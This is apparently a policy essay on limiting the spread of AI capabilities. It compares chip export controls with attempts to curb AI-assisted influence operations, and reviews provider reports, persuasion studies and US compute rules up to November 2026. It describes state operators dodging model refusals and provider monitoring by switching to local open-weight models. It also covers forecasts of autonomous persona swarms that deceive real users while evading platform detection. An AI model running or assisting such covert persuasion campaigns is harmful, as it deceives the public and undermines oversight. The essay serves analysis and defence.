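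Willing compliance by most other states is the condition furthest from being met. In the nuclear case, a government that gave up the bomb lost a weapon it might never have used, and gained some valuable assurance that its neighbours would not have one either. Few governments today worry much about a neighbour's language model, but going without the technology would hurt their own schools, factories and tax revenues. If most of the states now adopting national AI strategies resisted, the leaders would have to coerce dozens of them, and Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that they could not sustain enforcement on that scale.

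## Choosing which capabilities to control: the contrast with information operations

A government that cannot coerce dozens of states at once has to focus on capabilities where refusing to supply them will make a difference, and these aren't necessarily the most dangerous ones. Information operations, in which a state uses deception to shape opinion abroad, greatly worry governments, yet the methods that slow the spread of advanced chips do almost nothing to stop more states from gaining the ability to run such operations.

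### When denial can work

Denial means keeping a capability from a state by withholding something it needs. Six questions help to predict whether it will work:

- Is some necessary input scarce? Plutonium is scarce and text is not.
- Are there few suppliers? Two or three governments can agree to refuse a buyer. Among forty, somebody will sell.
- Can outsiders see the capability in use? If they can't, they will learn of a violation late or never.
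- Can they tell civilian use from military use? If they can't, a control aimed at armies also falls on hospitals and shops.
- Can anyone undo the spread? A supplier can stop servicing a machine, but nobody can recall a file.
- Does the task need the frontier at all? If an old model does the job, withholding the new one changes nothing.

A capability doesn't have to pass every test. Nuclear technology does badly on the fourth, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but the controls have worked fairly well because fissile material is so hard to make. Failing the last test is more serious, because the scarcity of frontier systems doesn't limit a task that can be done without them.

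### Distinguishability and integration

In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe built a theory of arms control around two properties of technology. One, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military version has its own path of development, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert one version into the other. When distinguishability is low, a state faces the detection problem, meaning it needs more information, from its own spies or from inspectors, to catch a cheat.

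Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in a state's armed forces and civilian economy. When it is high, inspectors who come to check one thing learn about many others. Inspectors confirming that a drone factory makes no armed drones, for example, would also learn how many drones of every kind the country could build in a war. Vaynman and Volpe call this the disclosure problem. It leads states to refuse inspections, even though other states demand more of them when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

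A study of 24 armament technologies, some of them counted in more than one period, covers 29 cases. Long-range rockets show how much it matters whether military and civilian uses can be told apart. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The United States asked for inspections, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the two sides agreed limits without inspectors. Military and civilian nuclear technology remained hard to tell apart, but the technology had few uses, so states could let inspectors in without exposing the rest of their armed forces.

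Five cases, including cyber weapons, drones and satellites after 1970, combined low distinguishability with high integration, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone. When the Carter administration tried to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the Space Shuttle, which could in principle grab a satellite as easily as repair one. The only agreement reached in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing verification system. CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), a Stanford notice for a talk by Vaynman and Volpe, also puts general-purpose AI models in the dead zone. It suggests that governments may do better to study how AI changes existing weapons, which are easier to govern.

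This placement is plausible but an extrapolation. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that serve only as components of weapons, such as microprocessors, and those that merely improve weapons, so none of their cases closely resembles an AI chip or a language model. Their theory is also about agreements between rivals who must check on each other, whereas a supplier who refuses to sell doesn't need to know what the buyer would have done with the goods. Low distinguishability makes denial harder but not impossible, because the supplier must either refuse civilian buyers such as hospitals along with military ones or rely on a promise it can't check.

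Distinguishability also varies between the parts of an AI system. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, finds ambiguity in inputs, capabilities, uses and deployment, but considers compute the most promising input for telling uses apart. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more cautious about compute, because even a cluster that outsiders can easily find may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once.

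### Two controls that wore out

The United States has restricted computer exports before. During the Cold War it required licences to export powerful computers, which weapons designers used to simulate nuclear explosions. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1991 Washington and Tokyo, whose companies built nearly all the world's supercomputers, agreed to define a supercomputer as any machine above 195 MTOPS. By 1994 the threshold had risen to 1,500. From January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters to the third tier, which included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military and above 7,000 if it was civilian. By early 2002 the threshold for that tier was 190,000.

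The thresholds rose because ordinary computers kept exceeding them. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop machine as a supercomputer, citing the export rules. Buyers could also link many cheap computers together, as NASA researchers had demonstrated in 1994 with a cluster of standard PCs. Despite the controls, Russian nuclear weapons laboratories obtained American computers in 1996 and 1997, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty over its part and paid $8.5 million.

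*Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, proposed a rule for setting such thresholds. The rule starts from a floor, the performance that a determined buyer can get despite export controls because the machines are small, common and easy to upgrade. A threshold below the floor burdens exporters without stopping anyone, and one above it is worth having only if some important military task needs more performance than the floor provides. The study put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach about 7,000 within two years, the level the government chose for its civilian threshold. In 2000 the General Accounting Office judged the whole system ineffective because it rated machines individually, while buyers could link many together.

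The control on supercomputers was also weak because a new nuclear power could build a bomb without one. The United States had designed much of its own arsenal on computers slower than a good workstation of the late 1990s. Frontier AI is different because no buyer can assemble a training cluster from desktop machines.

Encryption was harder to control because it is mathematics. Until the end of 1996, American law classed most encryption software as a munition. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export mass-market products, but only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, few enough for an attacker to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key from the Netscape browser in eight days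 using spare computers.

By then anyone who wanted strong encryption could get it. Phil Zimmermann had released the free program PGP in 1991, and supporters later exported its source code legally by printing it as a book, which volunteers abroad scanned. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The US government began to allow exports with 56-bit keys in late 1996, on conditions that it dropped two years later. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a review.

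The export rule did weaken the encryption that ordinary people outside the United States used for most of the 1990s, because they used whatever came with their browser. Controls on a few dominant suppliers can shape what most people use, even when determined users can get around them. They can also do lasting damage. Many web servers still supported export-grade keys long after the rule had gone, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

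### Four capabilities compared

The table applies the six tests to four things that governments might try to control in AI.

| | Compute | Talent | Cyber-offence | Information operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarce input?** | Yes: few factories can make advanced chips | Partly: few people have trained a frontier model | Partly: the strongest models are scarce, skilled hackers less so | No: a small model and some accounts are enough |
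| **Few suppliers?** | Yes: one Taiwanese company makes almost all the leading chips | No: universities in many countries teach the basics | Partly: few laboratories lead, but others follow within months | No: anyone can download a suitable model |
| **Visible use?** | Partly: a data centre is easy to find, its workload is not | Partly: a job is visible, advice is not | No: there is little to see before an attack | Partly: posts are public, their sponsors are hidden |
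| **Civilian and military use distinct?** | No: one cluster can serve both | No: the same skills serve both | No: defenders also search for flaws | No: campaigns need ordinary writing and translation |
| **Reversible spread?** | Partly: chips age and need replacing | No: people don't unlearn a method | Partly: a patch closes one flaw, but the skill remains | No: copies of the models are everywhere |
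| **Needs the frontier?** | Yes, for training a leading model | Yes, for advancing the frontier | Partly: more for finding new flaws than for using old ones | Hardly |

Compute is the best candidate for control because its scarcity makes up for the difficulty of telling harmful uses from legitimate ones. Information operations fail nearly every criterion for control, and they become partly visible only after the content is out. Even the company that supplies the model often can't tell whether a request is part of one. OpenAI (2025) describes a grey zone of requests for translation, code or help with a website, any of which could come from an honest business or a covert campaign.

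### Which states use which models

Most of the public evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. Unlike outside researchers, these companies can see what their customers type, but they cannot see what operators do with a model run on their own machines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing such cases, and October 2025. That count includes scams and hacking.

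Russia, China and Iran appear most often in reports of information operations that use AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds Saudi Arabia, and finds that operators mostly use AI to help with research, drafting and translation. Some of their material ended up on printed posters. By May 2026, Google had seen better tooling and more AI-generated narration, but nothing it considered a breakthrough. One pro-Russian campaign had probably cloned the voices of real journalists, which made fake news videos, an established tactic, more convincing.

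OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a state programme. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described 300 operators in one province, equivalent teams in others, thousands of accounts and more than 100 tactics, from mass posting to forged American court documents. The teams relied mainly on open-weight AI models running on their own machines, and one monthly report named China's DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI matched some of these claims to material online but could not confirm them all.

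In mid-October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards, but the model refused. At the end of the month the user came back with a report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT, so the refusal delayed it by two weeks at most.

A Russian network that the security firm Recorded Future calls CopyCop has also moved to local models. Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that the network had opened at least 200 fake news sites since March and was running uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 on its own servers. Western companies could therefore no longer stop it from generating text by cutting off its access to their models.

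Yet many operators still go to the trouble of using American products. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups in China that used ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to criticise American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI could not say why they chose ChatGPT over Chinese models. Perhaps it wrote better English, or perhaps it was the tool they knew, much as web users in the 1990s used whatever encryption came with their browser.

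### What the operations achieved

OpenAI rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform, to 6. Most score 1 or 2. The two Chinese campaigns about data centres and tariffs scored 1, with little or no engagement. OpenAI has an interest in that subject, since it builds data centres and one network had attacked the company, but a low score does little to support its warning. A Chinese campaign from 2025, which OpenAI named "Nine-emdash Line", scored 2, and OpenAI found that the campaign's own accounts were often the only ones replying to its posts.

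The "cyber special operations" did little better on public platforms. By the user's own account, one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3 per cent) had drawn over 300 shares or comments. The campaign against Takaichi produced YouTube videos with single-digit views, and its most-viewed cartoon had 108 views. Platforms took down almost 200 of its accounts within days. The harassment of Chinese dissidents seems to have been more effective, as people reportedly posted less or gave up, but it worked more through fear and false complaints to platforms than through persuasive writing.

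A Russian operation in Africa reached a somewhat larger audience with video newsreaders. OpenAI (2025) counted about 255,000 views across 50 of the operation's YouTube videos and between 87 and 63,300 views on each TikTok video, but found no sign that anyone had shared the YouTube videos further or that the media had cited them.

Operations scored higher when they placed material with real publishers. A Russian ChatGPT user placed articles on African news sites under the name Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from Bergen, and OpenAI rated the effort at the low end of Category 4. An Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, under seven invented bylines. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports a rating of 4 for those articles and 2 for the same operation's social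 media comments.

Part of this pattern comes from the scale itself, because Category 4 is defined by reaching the mainstream media. The scale measures how far material travelled, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, notes that the Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions.

The most successful case relied heavily on people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian group that ran a think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Its local staff interviewed experts and wrote most of its material, apparently unaware that they were working for Russians. The group also spread fake recordings. In one, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the government was about to cut off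 water to La Paz, and the government publicly denied it. This was the first operation OpenAI had rated 5.

That operation used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. Those reports are weak evidence of success. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* recounts that the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for even if they had played no part. The denials by politicians are better evidence, since the operators couldn't write those themselves.

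A Russian account in another operation provided something close to a natural experiment on how audience affects reach. It generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Six tweets prove little, and their wording differed, but the same model wrote them all at once, which suggests that the audience accounted for the more than 2,600-fold difference in views.

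### Do better models persuade better?

Frontier models might have a real advantage despite low reach, if they are much better at persuading the people they do reach. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues ran the largest test of this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with control groups.

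Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 points. Further training specifically for persuasion, and instructions to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o released some months apart differed by about 3.5 points, more than the trend implies for a hundredfold increase in compute. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

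The most important result for non-proliferation concerns a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Hackenburg and colleagues had it draft several replies at each turn and used a second model, trained on earlier conversations, to pick the most persuasive one. With that addition, it matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then a frontier model, at persuasion. A model of this size runs on a good laptop. The method takes some skill and a supply of human conversations to train on, but no government could expect to keep it from another state.

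When the researchers combined everything that worked, opinions moved by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had started out opposed. More than a third of the shift remained a month later. The most persuasive models also made more false claims. In an earlier experiment with 25,982 Americans, Hackenburg and colleagues tested single written messages from 24 models and found sharply diminishing returns to model size. Most of the larger models' advantage came from staying coherent and on topic, which small models can now do.

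Elections are a harder test, since many voters have already made up their minds. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that favoured one of the two main presidential candidates in 2024. The model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, with about 3,600 participants in total, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved by around 10 points.

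All these participants had agreed to take part and most stayed for several minutes, whereas a covert account on X first has to get people's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to allow for this and estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74. That is modestly less than the figure of about $100 for ordinary campaign methods, but the ordinary methods were much easier to scale up.

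The experiments also cover models only up to early 2025. Nobody has shown that persuasiveness keeps rising this slowly in the much stronger systems of late 2026, and a model that understood people far better than any human campaigner could be much more persuasive than the trend predicts. But open-weight models have also improved, and the best are now stronger than any in Hackenburg's study, so states already have access to the persuasive power it measured.

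### Why possession is already general

A chip embargo would do little to limit information operations, because they need little computing power. Suppose a state wants to hold a million conversations a day, and the model writes about 2,000 words in each, or some 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models produce). That makes 3 billion tokens a day. One advanced chip serving many users at once with an 8-billion-parameter model can produce something like 10,000 tokens a second, or 860 million a day, so four chips would be enough. If this rough estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the state needs forty. A very large model might take a few hundred chips, still a small fraction of the number needed to train one.

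AI has made these campaigns cheaper and more fluent without changing their basic form. In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a website with Russian links, before and after it began using an OpenAI model. With the model, the site published more than twice as many articles, and survey respondents found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones written by people.

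### What governments can still limit

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when a technology falls in the dead zone, states should try to manage behaviour rather than possession. The drawback is that states can then respond only after some harm has occurred. This drawback seems worth accepting for information operations, because a campaign has to pass through channels that other people own.

Accounts are the most obvious of these checkpoints. Platforms can remove fake ones quickly, as they did in the campaign against Takaichi, and an account with hundreds of thousands of followers takes far longer to replace than a batch of tweets. News editors are another checkpoint. OpenAI's investigators searched the Norwegian research database for Manuel Godsin and found nothing, a check any editor could have made before publishing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) looked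 at 36 articles on the website of the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community, and found that 34 had come from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Fortune (2026) contacted one of the listed experts, who hadn't known that the site was using her name. Other listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute rejects the claim that it is not a legitimate think tank.

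Governments can also target the money behind information operations. The Iranian operation looked like the work of a contractor, and the Chinese campaign about data centres probably came from a private company serving provincial governments. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, drafted a list of services for clients and a plan for African campaigns with an annual budget of up to $600,000. Contractors like these have bank accounts and staff, so governments can sanction or prosecute them. Sanctions won't reach a police unit in a Chinese province, but they could make hired campaigns scarcer for states without such units.

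Model companies can also help, mostly by monitoring how their models are used. OpenAI found the Burke Institute campaign because its operators used ChatGPT to write promotional posts, even though they had assembled the website without it. Banning an account does little harm to its owner, but publishing the evidence can ruin a front organisation that took a year to build. Investigators would lose this source of evidence if every operator moved to local models, which is an argument against making access so difficult that operators leave.

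Democracies have difficulty restricting foreign influence operations because foreign operators often amplify complaints that citizens sincerely hold. A rule broad enough to cover every such post would also restrict those citizens' speech. In 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation, saying that such work had led to the censorship of Americans. China and Russia would sign an agreement against foreign influence if it also covered uncensored news. The workable limits are narrower and cover deception about who is speaking, forged documents and threats against exiles.

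### Whether autonomous campaigns would reward the frontier again

So far distribution has been the weak point of AI-assisted campaigns, and a more capable model may be able to fix that. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X, and to decide when each should like, share or comment based on the persona's politics. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their content went viral, but the clients seem to have wanted lasting relationships more than sudden attention. Anthropic thought the work resembled a state campaign but could not confirm a link to a state.

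*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder et al., 2026) extends this into a forecast of thousands of agents that keep stable identities and memories, join real communities, test messages and adjust to the results with little supervision. Such an operation would depend on planning over weeks and recovering from mistakes, and frontier models have been much better at both than small ones. It would also have to evade platforms that use AI to find fake accounts. Its success would therefore depend on how good the attacker's model is compared with the defender's, and an operation using last year's model might get caught. If this argument is right, information operations would come to resemble cyber-offence, and controlling the strongest models would matter again.

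This could well happen, but the advantage would be temporary. Open-weight models have followed the frontier in other agent tasks within months, and a patient state can wait that long to influence Latin American opinion about Ukraine. Denial might give a government one election in which its rivals have weaker tools. The Russian group in Latin America also hired people and lied to them, a cheaper substitute for autonomous agents. A campaign would support the forecast if it built a large, genuine audience from nothing, without bought accounts or local staff, and failed when its operators switched to an older model.

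## Controlling compute

Chips are the easiest input to a frontier model to withhold, because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the rest outside China. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of these chips. It relies on lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

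In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Chip production should therefore stay concentrated for a while. Barnett also estimates that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips may need only a few to run. This means chip controls do more to limit who can build a frontier model than who can use one.

The United States can control chips that never enter its territory. Under its foreign direct product rule, goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology or software can require an American licence, and TSMC relies heavily on both. Controls on chipmaking equipment also need allies' cooperation. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own in 2023, after American pressure.

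### From the first controls to the H200

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began to require licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that kept most of the processing power but had slower connections to other chips.

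BIS closed that gap a year later. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the new version dropped the test of connection speed and added a limit on performance density, so that buyers couldn't get the same result from more, smaller chips. It also extended the licence requirement to some forty countries, and to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operated. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the aim was to restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military. In December 2024 BIS added supply-chain controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, which Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes.

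The Biden administration's last and most ambitious step was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted every country into three tiers. Close allies, in the first tier, could buy top chips almost freely. Each country in the second tier had a quota of about 50,000 top chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, and could double it through an agreement with Washington. China and other countries under an American arms embargo were in the third tier and could expect refusal. The rule also covered the weights of some closed models.

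The rule never took effect in practice. Industry and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The replacement took eighteen months.

US policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, then allowed sales that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 it began considering sales of the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 on the official measure. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), officials would now judge applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal.

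Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it sells for use in the United States. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the buyer must screen remote users. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) says that the US government takes 25 per cent of the sales, that the conditions have made approval difficult, and that Beijing is reportedly reluctant to buy.

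### The rule of November 2026

The 2023 controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but did not clearly stop them from renting time on those chips abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by trade lawyers. On 16 November 2026 the government released a rule against this practice, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. (It refers throughout to "Super Intelligence" chips, because a presidential order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence".)

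The central provision is a licence requirement that applies everywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). The same applies to companies from Macau and 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia and Iran, and to their subsidiaries anywhere. TPP is the official measure of chip power, calculated by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. Officials add up the TPP of all the chips these companies can access.

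Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't get around the limit if the sites operate together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the total covers "linked data centers", whether the links are physical or digital. This avoids a weakness of the 1990s supercomputer controls, which rated each machine separately. But a Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites and use them for separate jobs, such as small experiments or producing training data.

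Suppliers must also find out about their customers' customers. A company selling servers to a data centre in Johor has to obtain the data centre's checks on who rents its chips and who owns or controls those renters. If the data centre can't or won't provide this, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the requirement still applies after delivery, so a data centre that later switches to Chinese customers above the limit needs a licence then. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt, which helps online shops and social media companies.

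The 2023 controls covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China. In the new rule's preamble, BIS maintains that this phrase always included any data centre where such an entity used more than half of the computing power. Companies that thought they were renting lawfully may therefore have been breaking the law for three years, and BIS invites them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions contestable, but they give officials leverage when an operator resists the new checks.

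A second set of provisions covers places where chips go missing. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil join the list of countries to which nearly all shipments of advanced chips need a licence, bringing it to about 45. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that applications for the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, carry a presumption of approval, and that some approved companies there need no licence.

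The third target is Chinese companies that design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them. In 2024 researchers found TSMC-made silicon inside a Huawei AI processor, apparently ordered through another Chinese company. Since January 2025, a manufacturer has had to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, and the new rule removes some ways of doing so. The rule also affects some companies it doesn't target. According to Holland & Knight, designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless they already have individual approval.

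Finally, the rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its tiers, quotas and control on model weights. The replacement covers fewer countries but sets stricter volume limits. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer in most countries buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit on Chinese remote access.

The rule has two notable gaps. It governs exports, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. Officials will also review licence applications case by case and have not published the factors they will weigh, so a sympathetic Commerce Department could approve most applications.

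### What 12 million TPP can train

Nvidia's H100, a leading chip from 2022 that analysts still use as a unit of compute, has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them put a data centre over the limit of 12,000,000. With the newer B300, it takes 223. Better chips don't loosen the limit, because it applies to total performance rather than the number of chips.

Developers commonly train models with 16-bit operations, and an H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion of these a second (15,832 divided by 16). The cluster's 758 chips can therefore perform at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40 per cent of that peak, or 3.0 × 10¹⁷. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

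The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The capped cluster would perform one forty-third as many operations in 90 days and, with unchanged methods, would need more than ten years to complete such a run. Training with 8-bit operations, as some Chinese developers do, could roughly double the cluster's output, because halving the bit length lets a chip do twice as many operations at the same TPP.

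This is still a useful amount of computing power. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s for the final training of V3, the model underlying R1, which shook American share prices in January 2025. A cluster of 758 similar chips could repeat that training in about five months. A renter within the limit could therefore come close to the frontier of late 2024, though not that of 2026.

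### How quickly the limit wears out

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If this requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the capped cluster can match a 10²⁶ run after ln 43 / ln *r* years. Researchers' estimates of *r* differ enormously.

The most common estimate is that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who used data on models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. At this rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

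The estimate of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. It covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each level of capability, the author found each model that had reached it with less computing power than any earlier model, and measured how fast that minimum fell. A subjectively weighted average across the levels was about 60 times a year, and the median was 16. The author forecast about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

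Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews such estimates and settles on about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. It stresses that the evidence is poor. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can measure a long trend. Some of the trend lines are fitted to only a handful of models, and published error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year.

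| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Time until the capped cluster matches a 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 5.4 years |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 3.4 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 20 months |
| 20 times | MIRI's forecast | 15 months |
| 60 times | MIRI's weighted average | 11 months |

Small clusters may do worse than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ operations to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the measured progress comes from methods that, like this one, help most at large scale, a developer with few chips benefits less. The study's results imply progress of about 2.2 times a year,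 and at that rate the limit would last 4.7 years. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the conclusion requires extending the trend by another five orders of magnitude.

The high estimates may also partly reflect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can cut the compute needed by a factor of thirty or more, but it requires access to the stronger model. How long a chip threshold remains effective therefore depends partly on controls on trained models.

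Whether the threshold is adequate also depends on its purpose. Compute for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. If that continued for 3.4 years, frontier runs would be about 250 times bigger by the time the capped cluster could match one from today, which might satisfy a state that wanted only to keep its lead. But to keep a given capability out of reach, such as helping to design a weapon, BIS would have to lower the limit every year, whereas the supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s kept rising. If the compute needed for that capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, the limit would have to fall from 758 chips to about 250 after one year and 28 after three. If it fell by a factor of 60, the limit would have to be 13 chips after one year, and nobody can supervise every group of 13 chips.

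### Smuggled and rented chips

Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with deep ties to China, shows how one company could both rent chips to Chinese firms and divert them to China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American officials also suspect it of smuggling some of the chips into China.

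Customs data suggest that such diversion is widespread. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers who mislabel goods leaving Malaysia would produce this gap, but it doesn't prove what the shipments contained. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records to trace other chips to university purchases.

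Customers in China can rent access to chips in other countries, which requires no false labels. The investor Stephen Wu was quoted in the Korea Times article, published shortly before the November rule, as saying that a chip can sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". White House adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers, used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

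Estimates of how much each route contributes use the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The estimates are hard to compare because they cover different dates and some leave out chips abroad.

| Source of Chinese compute | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | More than a third in April 2026; about a fifth in November 2026, from a revised model (ChinaTalk) |
| Smuggled | About a third of the total through 2025, or 660,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI) |
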